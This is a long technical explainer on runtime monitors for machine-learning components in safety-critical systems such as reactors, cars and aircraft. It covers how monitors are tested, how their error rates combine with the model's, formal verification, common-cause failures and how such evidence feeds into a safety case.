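Ferreira and colleagues describe the usual ways to test monitors on images. Researchers test for new kinds of object by combining two image collections with different categories or by leaving some categories out of training. They imitate bad weather or a faulty camera by artificially corrupting images or changing the settings of a driving simulator. They imitate attacks by calculating small changes to images that cause the model to make errors.

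The choice of test anomalies can make a monitor look much better than it is. A monitor for a model that reads road signs should easily flag a photograph of a cat as unfamiliar, but a partly faded road sign is a much harder test and more likely to appear on a road.

A monitor's measured detection rate depends on the size of the sensor faults used to test it. Suppose the monitor's score on good readings follows a bell curve, and the threshold is three standard deviations above the average, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent. The monitor will detect a fault that raises the score by six standard deviations 99.9 per cent of the time. It will detect a fault that raises the score by three only half the time, and one that raises it by two only 16 per cent of the time. Developers who inject only the largest of these faults will therefore report a detection rate of 99.9 per cent.

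Engineers can find the smallest fault that makes the model's output dangerous, then test most heavily around that size. For the fuel-temperature network, they could increase the error in the plenum thermometer until the estimate is off by more than 10 °C. Smaller faults matter less, and much larger ones are usually easier to detect.

Slow faults need separate tests. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* reports a test in which a robot had to drive to a visual target that gradually deteriorated. The monitor raised the alarm after 21 episodes, and the robot could no longer find its way after 30. Replacing the target with a ruined one in a single step would not have shown that the monitor could detect gradual deterioration before the robot failed.

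To test a monitor on unfamiliar operating conditions, engineers can keep one kind of condition, such as every simulation with a severe pump failure, out of the development data and then test the monitor on it. The result may not carry over to other kinds of unfamiliar conditions. If the developers adjust the monitor because it did badly, the condition is no longer unfamiliar and they need another for the next test.

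Monitors often fail to match their published detection rates when tested differently. Ferreira and colleagues report that several methods that had done well in their original papers performed unsatisfactorily in a 2021 benchmark of safety monitors. Most detectors built to recognise unfamiliar inputs both missed many of the model's errors and rejected many correct outputs.

Tests on recorded data also don't show what the machine does next. A study that Ferreira and colleagues cite found safety violations in simulation that tests on recorded data had not revealed. In a simulator, engineers can run the same scenario with and without the monitor. The survey lists safety gain, residual hazard and availability loss as measures for comparing such runs.

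Suppose an aircraft leaves the runway in 40 of 1,000 simulated landings without the monitor and in 6 with it, and the monitor needlessly aborts 120 others. The safety gain is 34 landings per 1,000, the residual hazard is 6, and the availability loss is 120. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses these measures to assess a monitor for a car's perception system. The paper assumes that a separate monitor detects when the car leaves its operational design domain, so the scores cover only errors inside that domain.

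### The same error rates with a better model

How useful a rejection is depends on both the monitor and how often the model is wrong. In Chen and colleagues' test on familiar pump failures, 24 per cent of the network's estimates were wrong. The LADDR monitor rejected 86.5 per cent of these and 6.3 per cent of the correct estimates.

Suppose the same two rates applied to a model that is wrong on only 1 per cent of inputs. Out of 100,000 outputs:

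| | Wrong outputs | Correct outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 865 | 6,237 | 7,102 |
| Accepted | 135 | 92,763 | 92,898 |

Of the 92,898 accepted outputs, 135 are wrong, or about 0.15 per cent. The monitor has made the accepted outputs about seven times more reliable, but 6,237 of its 7,102 rejections, or 88 per cent, are needless. With the inaccurate network, only 19 per cent of rejections were needless, although the monitor's two error rates were the same.

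A developer who improves the model therefore has to reconsider the threshold, because the false-alarm rate that suited the old model may be too high for the new one. The developer also has to measure the two rates again, since they may change: the improved model's remaining errors could be harder to detect.

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes an early monitor that compares the pattern of active neurons in a network with the patterns recorded during training. On familiar images of German traffic signs, it gave a warning for 4.58 per cent of them. The network had misclassified 54.54 per cent of the images that triggered a warning, so nearly half the warnings were needless. The network must therefore have been wrong on at least 2.5 per cent of all images, and a more accurate network would probably have raised the share of needless warnings.

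### Running the monitor without authority

In trial operation without authority, the monitor receives live data and records what it would have done, while the plant runs as before. This trial is the best test of false alarms, because the data reflect noise, maintenance work and changes of operating mode that a simulation may leave out. It also shows how long each check takes on the real computer when other programs are running.

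If a monitor raises no false alarms in a trial of length T, the 95 per cent upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about 3/T. Showing that it raises no more than one a year therefore takes about three years of trial operation without any. Trials at ten similar plants could provide the same evidence in about four months, if the monitor has no weakness that shows up only in certain seasons.

Trial operation is a poor way to measure missed detections because, at ten dangerous episodes a year, collecting 3,000 would take 300 years. Engineers can partly make up for the shortage of episodes by adding artificial faults to the monitor's copy of the live signals. This tests the monitor on faults in real noise without affecting the plant.

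Engineers also have to find out which of the model's outputs were wrong. Ferreira and colleagues note that the true answer is often unavailable during operation, so engineers have to record the data and label them afterwards, and repeat this periodically because conditions change. People can label camera images by hand, but peak fuel temperature is not measured, so engineers would have to reconstruct each episode with a detailed simulation and accept its errors. The radar monitor described earlier stores its inputs and outputs for the latest 20 time steps so that engineers can analyse problems later.

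Testing a monitor that cannot act also provides no evidence about what its actions would do. If it had triggered an emergency shutdown, the plant's conditions and all later readings in the record would have been different. Engineers have to test the handover separately, in a closed-loop simulator and then on the plant under controlled conditions.

### Treating the monitor as an imperfect sensor

The measured error rates can be used to calculate the risk to the whole system. Most guarantees for the Simplex architecture assume that the decision module knows the plant's true state. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes an alternative that Sylvester Kaczmarek published the same year. Kaczmarek treats the monitor as a sensor that is sometimes wrong, with a measured miss rate, a false-alarm rate and a distribution of detection latencies, and uses these to derive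 an upper bound on the probability that the system fails within a given period.

A simple bound of this general type, though not Kaczmarek's own formula, is

P(failure within T) ≤ λT (m + l + f) + aTg

Here λ is the rate of dangerous episodes, m is the probability that the monitor misses one, l is the probability that it responds too late, and f is the probability that the fallback fails to recover. The rate of false alarms is a, and g is the probability that the fallback causes harm when it takes over after a false alarm.

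Suppose there is one dangerous episode per 1,000 hours and the system runs for 100 hours. If m is 0.001, l is 0.004 and f is 0.001, the first part of the bound is

0.1 × 0.006 = 0.0006

If there is one false alarm every ten hours and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the second part is

10 × 0.0001 = 0.001

The total is 0.0016, or one failure in 625 such periods. In this example, false alarms contribute more to the risk than real faults do. Late responses contribute four times as much as misses, so a faster computer would help more than a more sensitive detector.

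The result depends on the accuracy of the rates used to calculate it. Engineers should set m to the upper bound from the test even if the test recorded no misses, because the true rate may still be above zero. If m, l, f and g are each 95 per cent bounds, the confidence that all four hold may be as low as 80 per cent. Engineers also have to measure m on inputs that mislead the model, because the same input may cause both the model and the monitor to fail.

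Another approach is to calculate how a series of errors affects the machine. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) starts from the measured errors of a network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline. Researchers sorted 11,108 images into five positions across the runway and counted the network's estimates for each position. The network was right for 62 per cent of all the images. For the 398 images from the position furthest to one side, it was right for 25 per cent and placed the aircraft in the centre for another 38 per cent.

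The researchers used these shares as transition probabilities, the chances of moving from one state to another, in a mathematical model of the aircraft. Probabilistic model checking can then calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the runway. The researchers also made a second table for the 9,125 images that passed a runtime check. For the position furthest to one side, the share of right answers rose only from 25 to 30 per cent, so the check removed few of the errors there.

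*Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) lists airbags, pacemakers and satellites as applications of the technique, and notes that the analysis can require a lot of computation when probabilities are very low or the system has many components.

A model of this kind can also underestimate the chance of repeated errors. If it draws each error independently, the chance that the network reports "centre" ten times in a row from the edge of the runway is 0.38 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 16,000. But if a shadow causes the error, the network may repeat it for as long as the shadow is there, and ten in a row could be nearly as likely as one.

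Al-Eryani points out that such calculations require random errors with a measurable rate. An attacker who controls some of the measurements can choose them so that a safe and an unsafe course of events look identical to the monitor, and no miss rate from earlier tests applies in that case.

### What formal verification can prove

A simple monitor can be small enough for engineers to prove facts about it that hold for every input. The car from the Simplex example, with speed v, braking rate b and distance d from the wall, shows how such a proof works. At each step of length Δt, the switch lets the learned controller continue only if

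d − vΔt ≥ v² / (2b)

Suppose the car can stop in time at the start, and the learned controller cannot raise its speed. If the condition holds, the car covers at most vΔt before the next check, so it can still stop then. If the condition fails, the switch brakes immediately, and the previous check ensured that there is enough room. By repeating this argument at each step, engineers can prove that the car never hits the wall.

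The proof covers any command the learned controller might give, so nobody has to analyse the neural network. But it applies only if the speed and distance readings are right, the brakes work as specified and each check runs on time. Engineers have to confirm those conditions in other ways, such as by testing the sensors, the brakes and the computer.

NASA researchers have made this kind of argument reusable. *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) describes the Simplex architecture in a mathematical language that combines program steps with continuous motion. Engineers who fit their own system into the framework get its safety properties by construction, even when the inner workings of some components are unknown. The same team applies the approach to uncrewed aircraft in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*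 (2024).

Exhaustive checking is another option when the switching logic has few states. Kaczmarek's *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications* describes a supervisor for a lunar rover with simple rules that require, for example, a speed below 0.5 metres per second and any predicted collision to be more than 2 seconds away. Its switching logic has 5 states and 12 transitions, and an exhaustive check confirmed that it always reaches a safe state. Each rule was also tested on more than 10,000 artificial states.

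These checks show that the supervisor follows its rules, but not that 2 seconds is enough time to stop. The timing measurements also fall short of a guarantee, which would require an upper limit on how long the supervisor can take. It finished within 0.48 milliseconds in 99 per cent of cycles, but with a cycle every 2 milliseconds, the remaining 1 per cent amounts to five slower cycles every second.

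Proofs can also cover monitors that estimate risk from incomplete observations. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) models a system that moves between hidden states with known probabilities, while the monitor receives only indirect observations. The monitor should raise an alarm when the probability of an unsafe state exceeds a chosen threshold. The method constructs monitors with a proof that they never misclassify a series of observations by this standard. Checking a proposed monitor is computationally hard in general, and the prototype is limited in what it can handle.

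Even such a monitor can miss unsafe states. If the threshold is 10 per cent and the observations imply a risk of 8 per cent, the monitor correctly raises no alarm, although the system is unsafe in 8 out of 100 such cases. The proof also depends on the probabilities in the model, which engineers often have to estimate from data.

For an input monitor such as LADDR, engineers could prove that the program accepts a reading only if it lies within a set distance of at least one training example. This would not prove that the network's estimate is right within that distance, because its accuracy there depends on how the fuel temperature behaves between the examples. A monitor that is itself a neural network, such as an autoencoder, is harder to verify, for the same reasons the model is. Engineers can still prove that the switch responds correctly whenever the monitor's score crosses the threshold,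 but they need tests to find out how often the score is wrong.

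## Can the monitor fail together with the model?

Suppose a model is wrong on 1 per cent of its inputs, and its monitor missed 10 per cent of the bad inputs in a general test. If the two kinds of failure were independent, the system would use a wrong output on 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, of inputs. But the inputs that the model gets wrong may also be hardest for the monitor to recognise. If the monitor misses half of them, the system uses a wrong output on 0.5 per cent of inputs, five times as many.

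A missed detection here is a wrong output that the monitor accepts. Monitors can realistically miss half of these errors. In Dario and colleagues' test on undegraded runway images, the three monitors together accepted 52 per cent of the detector's errors. To estimate how often a wrong output is accepted, engineers can safely multiply the model's error rate only by the monitor's miss rate on that model's own errors. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports results that give such a rate. A neural network failed its safety requirement in 31 of 100 difficult runs, and the monitor detected 29 of those failures.

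### Some inputs are hard for both

Engineers faced the same problem when they first tried to make software reliable by having separate teams write two versions of a program. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why such versions tend to fail together even if the teams never communicate. Some cases are harder than others, so when one version fails, it is a sign that the case is hard and that the other version is more likely to fail too.

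Suppose one case in ten is hard, and each version fails on 10 per cent of the hard cases and on none of the easy ones. Each then fails on 1 per cent of all cases, and multiplying gives 0.01 per cent for both together. In fact both fail on 10 per cent of 10 per cent of the hard cases, which is 0.1 per cent of all cases. The general formula is

P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the overall failure rates, and θ_A and θ_B are the probabilities that each version fails on a particular case. The covariance is positive if θ_A and θ_B tend to be high on the same cases. In the example it is 0.0009, nine times the product of p_A and p_B.

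The second version still reduces failures from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports that, in experiments, diverse software made failures ten to a hundred times rarer on average. Littlewood and Rushby caution that such an average is weak evidence about any particular system.

### A better model can make the monitor less effective

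The monitor's miss rate can also change when developers retrain the model. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this by having a neural network drive a simulated car through city traffic. The monitor used a laser scanner to detect obstacles and brake before a collision. It had a different sensor from the network and did not use machine learning, so the two had little in common.

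The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version on 2,400 trips. They recorded every trip without the monitor, then replayed it and let the monitor brake only during the last two seconds before a crash. The monitor could therefore prevent crashes but never cause one.

In light traffic, the network's crash rate without the monitor fell from 0.50 per kilometre in the second version to 0.29 in the fifth. The share of crashes that the monitor prevented also fell, from 76 to 57 per cent, because the extra training had mostly removed crashes that the monitor could have prevented anyway. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the fifth version crashed 26 per cent less often than the second when both ran without the monitor, but 18 per cent more often when both ran with it.

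If the monitor had worked as well with the fifth version as with the second, the fifth would have averaged 0.107 crashes per kilometre over all traffic conditions. The simulated rate was 0.174, so a prediction that assumed the monitor's success would stay the same would have been 39 per cent too low.

These cars were far from roadworthy, and Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists but do not estimate how common it is. Even so, a safety argument cannot assume that the effect is absent. They conclude that developers have to test the model and monitor together after every change to the model, which takes much more work than testing each separately.

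### What the two share, and what it costs to separate them

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes both the model and the monitor fail. Errors in the training data are an obvious possible cause. If a simulation gives the wrong fuel temperature for some combination of flow and plenum temperature, the network learns the wrong value. LADDR then compares the network's estimate with the same wrong value and accepts the estimate. Engineers can address this by building the monitor from separate data, which for the reactor would mean developing and validating a second simulator.

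Madahar and Ashmore (2019), in *Rethinking Diversity in the Context of Autonomous Systems*, suggest that machine learning could make diverse software cheaper to produce. Training a second network is cheaper than hiring a second team of programmers, but two networks trained on the same data can have the same gaps.

A monitor that reads the model's internal values also depends on the model. On undegraded runway images, Dario and colleagues' monitor of this kind caught about 20 per cent of the detector's errors. Under the heaviest artificial noise, the detector was wrong on 82 per cent of images, and the monitor caught only 6 per cent of these errors. The separate image monitor caught them all, but only because it rejected every image.

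Ferreira and colleagues point out that separation also has a drawback, because a monitor that never examines the network cannot easily predict the network's particular mistakes. They recommend such monitors where the operational design domain (ODD) is clear and the model is reliably correct inside it.

Using several monitors that depend on different information is a good compromise. On their own, the three runway monitors missed 77, 80 and 80 per cent of the detector's errors. If these misses were unrelated, 49 per cent of the errors would get past all three, which is close to the measured 52 per cent. Each monitor caught some errors that the others missed, but together they also rejected a large number of correct results.

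A faulty sensor can mislead both the model and its monitor if both use its readings. DARE could detect a drifting thermometer because the flow reading stayed accurate. A fault in shared electronics could shift both readings to another familiar combination, and DARE would accept it. Nuclear protection systems therefore often use physically different measurements, such as temperature and pressure, for different channels. The extra instruments cost money to install and calibrate, and they have errors of their own. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) used separate customer meters in a simulated power grid to check requests to release more solar power. The check rejected 22 per cent of safe requests, although all the safe requests in the test came within 1 per cent of the voltage limit. Separate evidence also matters if someone manipulates the inputs, because a monitor that relies on the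 same false data as the model cannot check it independently.

A wrong assumption about the plant is harder to find, because it may be in the requirements for both the model and the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power from two engines in February 2005 on a flight from Hong Kong to London. There was plenty of fuel on board, but it was in the wrong tanks. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever one it rated healthier. A fault stopped that computer's commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could have warned the crew, but the warning system ignored it unless both computers had failed. The pumps and the warning both failed because the design relied on the same mistaken idea of a "healthy" computer.

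Littlewood and Rushby recommend that a monitor check a condition that matters directly for safety, such as the distribution of fuel among the tanks, instead of repeating the component's own requirements. Someone then has to work out these conditions independently and may still leave one out. *Taming Silent Failures* attributes the two failures its monitor missed to a gap in the monitor's specification.

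Shared hardware is easier to identify. If the model and monitor run on one computer, a failed power supply stops both, and an overloaded processor can delay both. Dividing the computer into virtual machines, as Nesti and colleagues did for their pendulum and rover, protects against software crashes but not against a failed processor. A second computer protects against both, but it adds weight, uses more power and needs another connection that can fail. Because a failed monitor cannot raise an alarm, the fallback must also start when the monitor's signal stops.

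### Slow drift

Updates meant to keep a monitor accurate can stop it from detecting sensor drift. Suppose the neutron detectors in a boiling water reactor lose 1 per cent of their original sensitivity each month, and a monitor rejects readings more than 10 per cent below its reference data. If the reference data stay the same, the monitor will raise an alarm in the eleventh month. But if engineers retrain the network and update the reference data every six months, the readings stay less than 9 per cent below the latest reference for the first three years, and the monitor never raises an alarm. By then the detectors read 36 per cent too low, and the network predicts equally low values.

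To prevent this, engineers can keep a fixed reference, such as the original data or a separately calibrated instrument, and compare every update with it. The comparison produces more alarms after legitimate changes, such as a new fuel design, and someone has to investigate each alarm before approving the update.

The plant can also drift without changing the readings. If ageing fuel conducts heat less well, it runs hotter at the same flow and plenum temperature. The network's estimate is then too low, even though its inputs still resemble its training data. No check on those inputs can detect the change, so engineers would have to inspect the fuel or repeat the simulations with updated properties.

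*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists a monitor that becomes out of date, as sensors degrade or the environment changes, among the reasons to doubt a monitored design. Like the model, an unchanged monitor can therefore become unreliable, so engineers need to schedule checks of the monitor even if they never retrain the model.

### Pairing a complex channel with one that may be perfect

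Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. Their work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the early 1990s. The plant's primary protection system ran about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, and either system could shut down the reactor.

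For such a pair, let p_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails when the plant needs it. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect. "Perfect" means that its design will never cause a critical failure, however long it operates. The argument has four steps:

1. If B is perfect, the system does not fail, because B shuts down the reactor whenever necessary.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst: it fails every time A fails.
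3. The system therefore fails, at most, when A fails and B is imperfect.
4. Whether B is imperfect is a permanent fact about its design. It is the same for every emergency, so it gives no information about whether A will fail in this one.

The last step allows the multiplication:

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

This step is not valid for two fallible channels, because a failure of B suggests that the present case is hard, which makes A more likely to fail too. Knowing only that B is imperfect does not indicate whether the case is hard. The bound assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so it already allows for complete dependence between their failures.

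If A fails once in 1,000 emergencies and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the bound is 1 in 100,000. But nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and doubts about them may be linked. If A fails in a test because its designers misunderstood the plant, assessors may wonder whether the designers of B made the same mistake. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for causes that affect both channels:

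P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which raises the total to 2 in 100,000. Suppose engineers then improve both channels until p_A and p_B are each 1 in 10,000. The product falls to 1 in 100 million, but the total is still slightly above 1 in 100,000 because C has not changed. After a certain point, further work on either channel barely lowers the total unless it also reduces the common causes.

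Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, offer another way to handle linked doubts, which is to multiply the claimed limits and add the doubts about them. If assessors are 95 per cent confident in their limit for p_A and 90 per cent confident in their limit for p_B, they can be at least 85 per cent confident in the product of the two limits.

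For a component that runs continuously under a monitor, Littlewood and Rushby give a similar bound on the rate of undetected failures:

rate ≤ M + F × p_B

F is the component's failure rate, p_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures caused by anything the component and monitor share, such as sensors. Suppose the fuel-temperature network gives a dangerously low estimate ten times a year, the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and a shared sensor causes both to fail once in 50 years. The bound, M + F × p_B, is then 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03 failures a year, and the shared sensor accounts for two thirds of it.

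This figure averages over the assessors' uncertainty about the monitor. A real plant has one monitor, which either has a flaw or does not. If it is flawed, all ten dangerous estimates a year could get past it.

### Can a monitor fitted to data be perfect?

Engineers could prove that LADDR's program calculates its distances correctly, but the bound requires a monitor that never accepts a dangerous estimate. Littlewood and Rushby say that a single failure in testing rules out a claim of perfection. LADDR accepted 635 wrong estimates when tested on familiar pump failures, so engineers could not claim that it is perfect for that network.

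DARE accepted no wrong estimates in its simulated tests, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone cannot justify very high confidence, and that engineers must thoroughly understand how critical components work. An autoencoder used as a monitor would not meet that requirement.

Even a simple, fully verified rule can be a poor indicator of danger. In May 1997, while the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls, the aircraft rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. A monitor treated any roll that fast as evidence of faulty data, so it reset part of the electronics, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank for a while. The monitor had followed its rule correctly, but the rule did not allow for a stalled aircraft.

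Littlewood and Rushby conclude that perfection is the wrong measure for such a rule, because its accuracy varies between situations. Its designers should instead estimate how often it is wrong. The same applies to any threshold fitted to data. Engineers can still use the bound if they add a separate, simple check on the plant with its own trusted sensors, such as the braking-distance condition for the car. The data-fitted monitor can then reduce how often the system needs that check, but should not replace it in the calculation.

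### Letting the monitor use the model's outputs

A monitor that is completely separate from the learned model can be too cautious. For example, a laser-based monitor may detect an obstacle beside the road and brake unnecessarily because it has no information about where the car's lane is. The learned software may already have located the lane, but designers normally keep such unverified information out of the safety system.

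*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) allows the monitor to rely on a learned component under certain conditions. The monitor detects obstacles with a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm, which is guaranteed to find any obstacle that is tall enough for its distance. It then uses the learned lane detector to choose a response. It brakes to a stop for an obstacle in the car's lane, only releases the throttle for one in the next lane, and ignores anything beyond that lane.

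The researchers draw the software as a diagram in which arrows show where one function's faults can affect another. The monitor guards a learned obstacle detector, and it may use another learned function only if no path of arrows leads from that function to the detector or from the detector to that function. This rule excludes any earlier processing stage that feeds the detector, because one fault there could cause errors in both the detector and the monitor. It also excludes functions that use the detector's output, because they would create a loop that the proof does not cover.

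Under these conditions, the car still stops if the obstacle detector fails while the lane detector works. If both fail, neither Synergistic Simplex nor its stricter predecessor, Perception Simplex, guarantees safety, and Synergistic Simplex gives less protection. Suppose a lane fault causes a dangerous action 20 per cent of the time, an undetected obstacle does so 50 per cent of the time, and a lane fault misleads the monitor 40 per cent of the time. With both faults present, Bansal and colleagues' formulas give a 60 per cent chance of a dangerous action without a monitor, 20 per cent with Perception Simplex and 36 per cent with Synergistic Simplex.

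They tested the design in a driving simulator by making the learned software ignore a stationary obstacle, with ten runs for each test:

| | No monitor | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |

There were no collisions with the obstacle in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex took about 15 seconds to complete a route, compared with 10.5 seconds without a monitor.

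Information can also flow from the monitor to the planning software. In a separate simulator, the monitor reported the obstacle and let the software propose a new path before braking. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. Sharing information in this direction carries less risk because the monitor checks the new path before accepting it.

The improvement is large, but the tests assumed correct lane detection, working sensors and stationary obstacles. The condition on paths also does not rule out common causes of failure. One neural network produced both the lane and obstacle estimates from the same camera and laser data. The design permits the link because neither estimate depends on the other, but a dirty lens could make both wrong.

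*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) gives the stricter rule that a monitor may use unverified information if the monitor's guarantee holds even when that information is wrong. Using the model's suggestions to choose from a list of verified actions is harmless because they can only shorten the list, but skipping verification when the model reports high confidence breaks the rule.

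LADDR's use of the network's estimate passes this test. If the widths stay the same, adding the estimate to the comparison can only increase the distance to each training example, so a bad estimate can never make LADDR accept a reading it would have rejected on flow and temperature alone. Synergistic Simplex does not pass, because a wrong lane estimate can make it release the throttle instead of making an emergency stop.

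## What must the safety case argue?

The Littlewood and Rushby bound combines a few failure rates into a limit on the risk, but engineers still have to show in the safety case that those rates apply to their plant. Stroud (2026), in *Assurance Cases*, traces safety cases to Lord Cullen's report on the 1988 fire that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform. Offshore operators in Britain must now show that they have identified the major hazards and reduced the risks to people to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Most other regulated industries there use safety cases too.

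Engineers at Adelard build a safety case from claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. A reviewer can challenge any part with a "defeater", a specific doubt that the engineers must refute or concede. Ideally, no credible doubt or new evidence would change the decision to use the system.

### The hazard and the top claim

For the fuel-temperature network, the main hazard is an estimate that is too low, because the system may then recommend too little pump speed. The top claim might be:

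*When one pump slows while the reactor is at full power with its present fuel, use of the network's estimate lets the peak fuel temperature exceed 685 °C no more than once in 100 years, and the remaining risk is ALARP.*

The conditions in this claim matter as much as the number. The claim covers only the failure of one pump because the network learned only from that accident. It specifies full power because a reactor can have the same flow and plenum temperature at different powers. It specifies the fuel because another fuel design could run hotter at the same readings.

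Stroud lists five kinds of step that lead from a claim down to its evidence:

- **Concretion** makes a vague claim exact. "The fuel is safe" becomes "the peak fuel temperature stays below 685 °C".
- **Decomposition** splits a claim into parts, such as one about high estimates and one about low ones.
- **Substitution** replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing. Engineers test the network on a simulated reactor and argue that the result holds for the real one.
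- **Calculation or proof** derives a result, such as the time left before the fuel reaches its limit.
- **Evidence incorporation** attaches a result, such as the number of missed faults in a test, to the claim it directly supports.

Substitution is the step most open to doubt here, because every fuel temperature in the training and test data came from a simulator. Adelard warns that it will be hard to build confidence in a model trained only on simulated data, since even the most detailed simulation simplifies reality and nobody can predict how small changes in the data will affect the model. An error in the simulator would affect both the network and the monitor, and the test would count the resulting wrong estimates as correct.

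Engineers can allow for this with a margin. Suppose they accept network errors of up to 10 °C and conclude that the simulator is never more than 15 °C too cool. The system should then treat the fuel as being at its limit when the estimate reaches

685 − 10 − 15 = 660 °C

### Tolerate, prevent or outweigh

Adelard's March 2026 report to Britain's nuclear regulator takes the position that engineers are very unlikely to gain enough confidence in a learned component by itself. Most of the argument therefore has to concern the system around it. For each hazard, Adelard offers a choice of three claims:

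- The system can tolerate the component's failure.
- The failure could cause harm, but other parts of the system prevent it.
- The failure could cause harm, but the component prevents or reduces more significant risks, and the remaining risk is ALARP.

A real safety case would probably combine them. The reactor can tolerate an estimate that is somewhat too high, because it only leads to extra cooling. Engineers could make low estimates tolerable too by restricting the pump speeds the system may recommend. If every permitted speed keeps the fuel below its limit in every accident the claim covers, no estimate can cause the hazard, and safety no longer depends on the monitor.

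But Adelard points out that a random number generator could pass the same test. Engineers would still have to show that the network works better than a conventional method, and it would have little room to improve on that method if the range of permitted speeds were narrow.

If some pump speeds are unsafe, the case has to claim that the monitor and the fallback will prevent them. Adelard doubts that a conventional system could take over a learned component's whole task, because engineers would have used such a system from the start. It expects most handovers to go to a person. That person may be unable to spot a bad fuel-temperature estimate, because there is no instrument to compare it with, so the case should not claim that operators will notice the error. It could claim that they will follow a written shutdown procedure when the display marks the estimate as invalid, if exercises show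 that they have time to do so.

The third claim, about the errors that remain, needs evidence of a real benefit. If the network prevents four emergency shutdowns a year but false alarms from its monitor cause five, the plant is worse off by that measure. Adelard makes the same point about unnecessary shutdowns. It also doubts that a component with only a marginal benefit on some inputs could meet the ALARP test if it introduces significant new hazards.

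### Where the monitor has to act

Adelard describes the monitor's task with three regions. The **safe region** contains the conditions in which the system remains safe, according to the hazard analysis. The **effective region** contains the conditions in which specifications and tests show that the component works. The **operational envelope** contains the conditions expected in normal use, and should lie inside the other two.

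Suppose, for simplicity, that engineers define all three by the coolant flow during a pump failure. The operational envelope ends at 300 kilograms per second and the effective region at 263, the lowest flow in one version of the training data. Below 240, the fuel could exceed its limit. If the flow falls from 300 by 5 kilograms per second every second, it reaches 263 after 7.4 seconds and 240 after 12 seconds.

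If detection, switching and recovery take 3 seconds in total, the monitor can accept readings until the flow reaches 263. It must reject them below that, because the evidence for the network doesn't cover lower flows. If the response takes 6 seconds, the monitor has to act at 270, while the network is still working properly. Waiting until 263 would make the recovery 1.4 seconds too late.

The plant can also be inside one region but outside another. A reactor running at low power may be safe even though nobody has tested the network at that power. The monitor should reject the estimate, but the plant does not need an emergency shutdown. Conversely, the network may correctly estimate a fuel temperature of 690 °C, which puts the plant outside the safe region. The system needs that estimate to respond.

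Adelard cautions that real boundaries are less clear than this. A learned component can perform badly in places inside its effective region, and engineers may be unable to tell whether that region covers the whole operational envelope. They can restrict the operational design domain (ODD) to conditions that a monitor can check, or even to inputs close to ones they have tested, but the model then loses much of its ability to extrapolate. This loss matters less for a network with two inputs than for one that reads camera images. For a camera, it may be easier to change the surroundings, for example by installing lights so that the images are never too dark.

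### Claims, evidence and doubts

The top claim for the fuel-temperature network depends on several smaller ones:

| Claim | Evidence | A reviewer's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers have found the ways in which a low estimate can cause harm | Analysis of every later step that uses the estimate | Nobody can list all the ways a learned component may fail |
| The simulator's fuel is at most 15 °C too cool | Comparison of simulated and measured coolant temperatures | Coolant measurements test the fuel temperature only indirectly |
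| The monitor rejects dangerously low estimates | Tests with injected faults and unfamiliar accidents | One simulator supplied the training data, the monitor's examples and the tests |
| The fallback keeps the fuel below its limit without new estimates | Calculation of the fastest heating, and tests of the handover | The last accepted estimate may already have been wrong |
| A separate system shuts down the reactor if the monitor or fallback fails | Conventional design review and testing | It may share a flow meter with the network |
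| The network reduces the overall risk | Comparison with the plant's existing procedures | The benefit may exist only in simulation |

Engineers can partly answer the doubt about the fallback. The earlier calculation starts from an accepted estimate of 640 °C, adds 2 °C per second, and reaches the lowered limit of 660 °C after ten seconds. But if the monitor can take 3 seconds to detect a bad input, any estimate accepted in the last 3 seconds is suspect. The system should start from an estimate at least 3 seconds old and assume the fastest heating since then. If the estimate from 3 seconds ago was also 640 °C, only seven seconds remain before the limit. This method covers bad inputs that the monitor detects late, but not those it misses.

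The claim about the monitor has the largest gap in its evidence. The published tests of DARE, the distance-based monitor, support at best an upper limit of about 1.2 per cent on the chance of a miss. With ten dangerous episodes a year, as in the earlier example, that limit allows 0.12 misses a year, or one every eight or nine years, while the top claim permits only one every 100 years.

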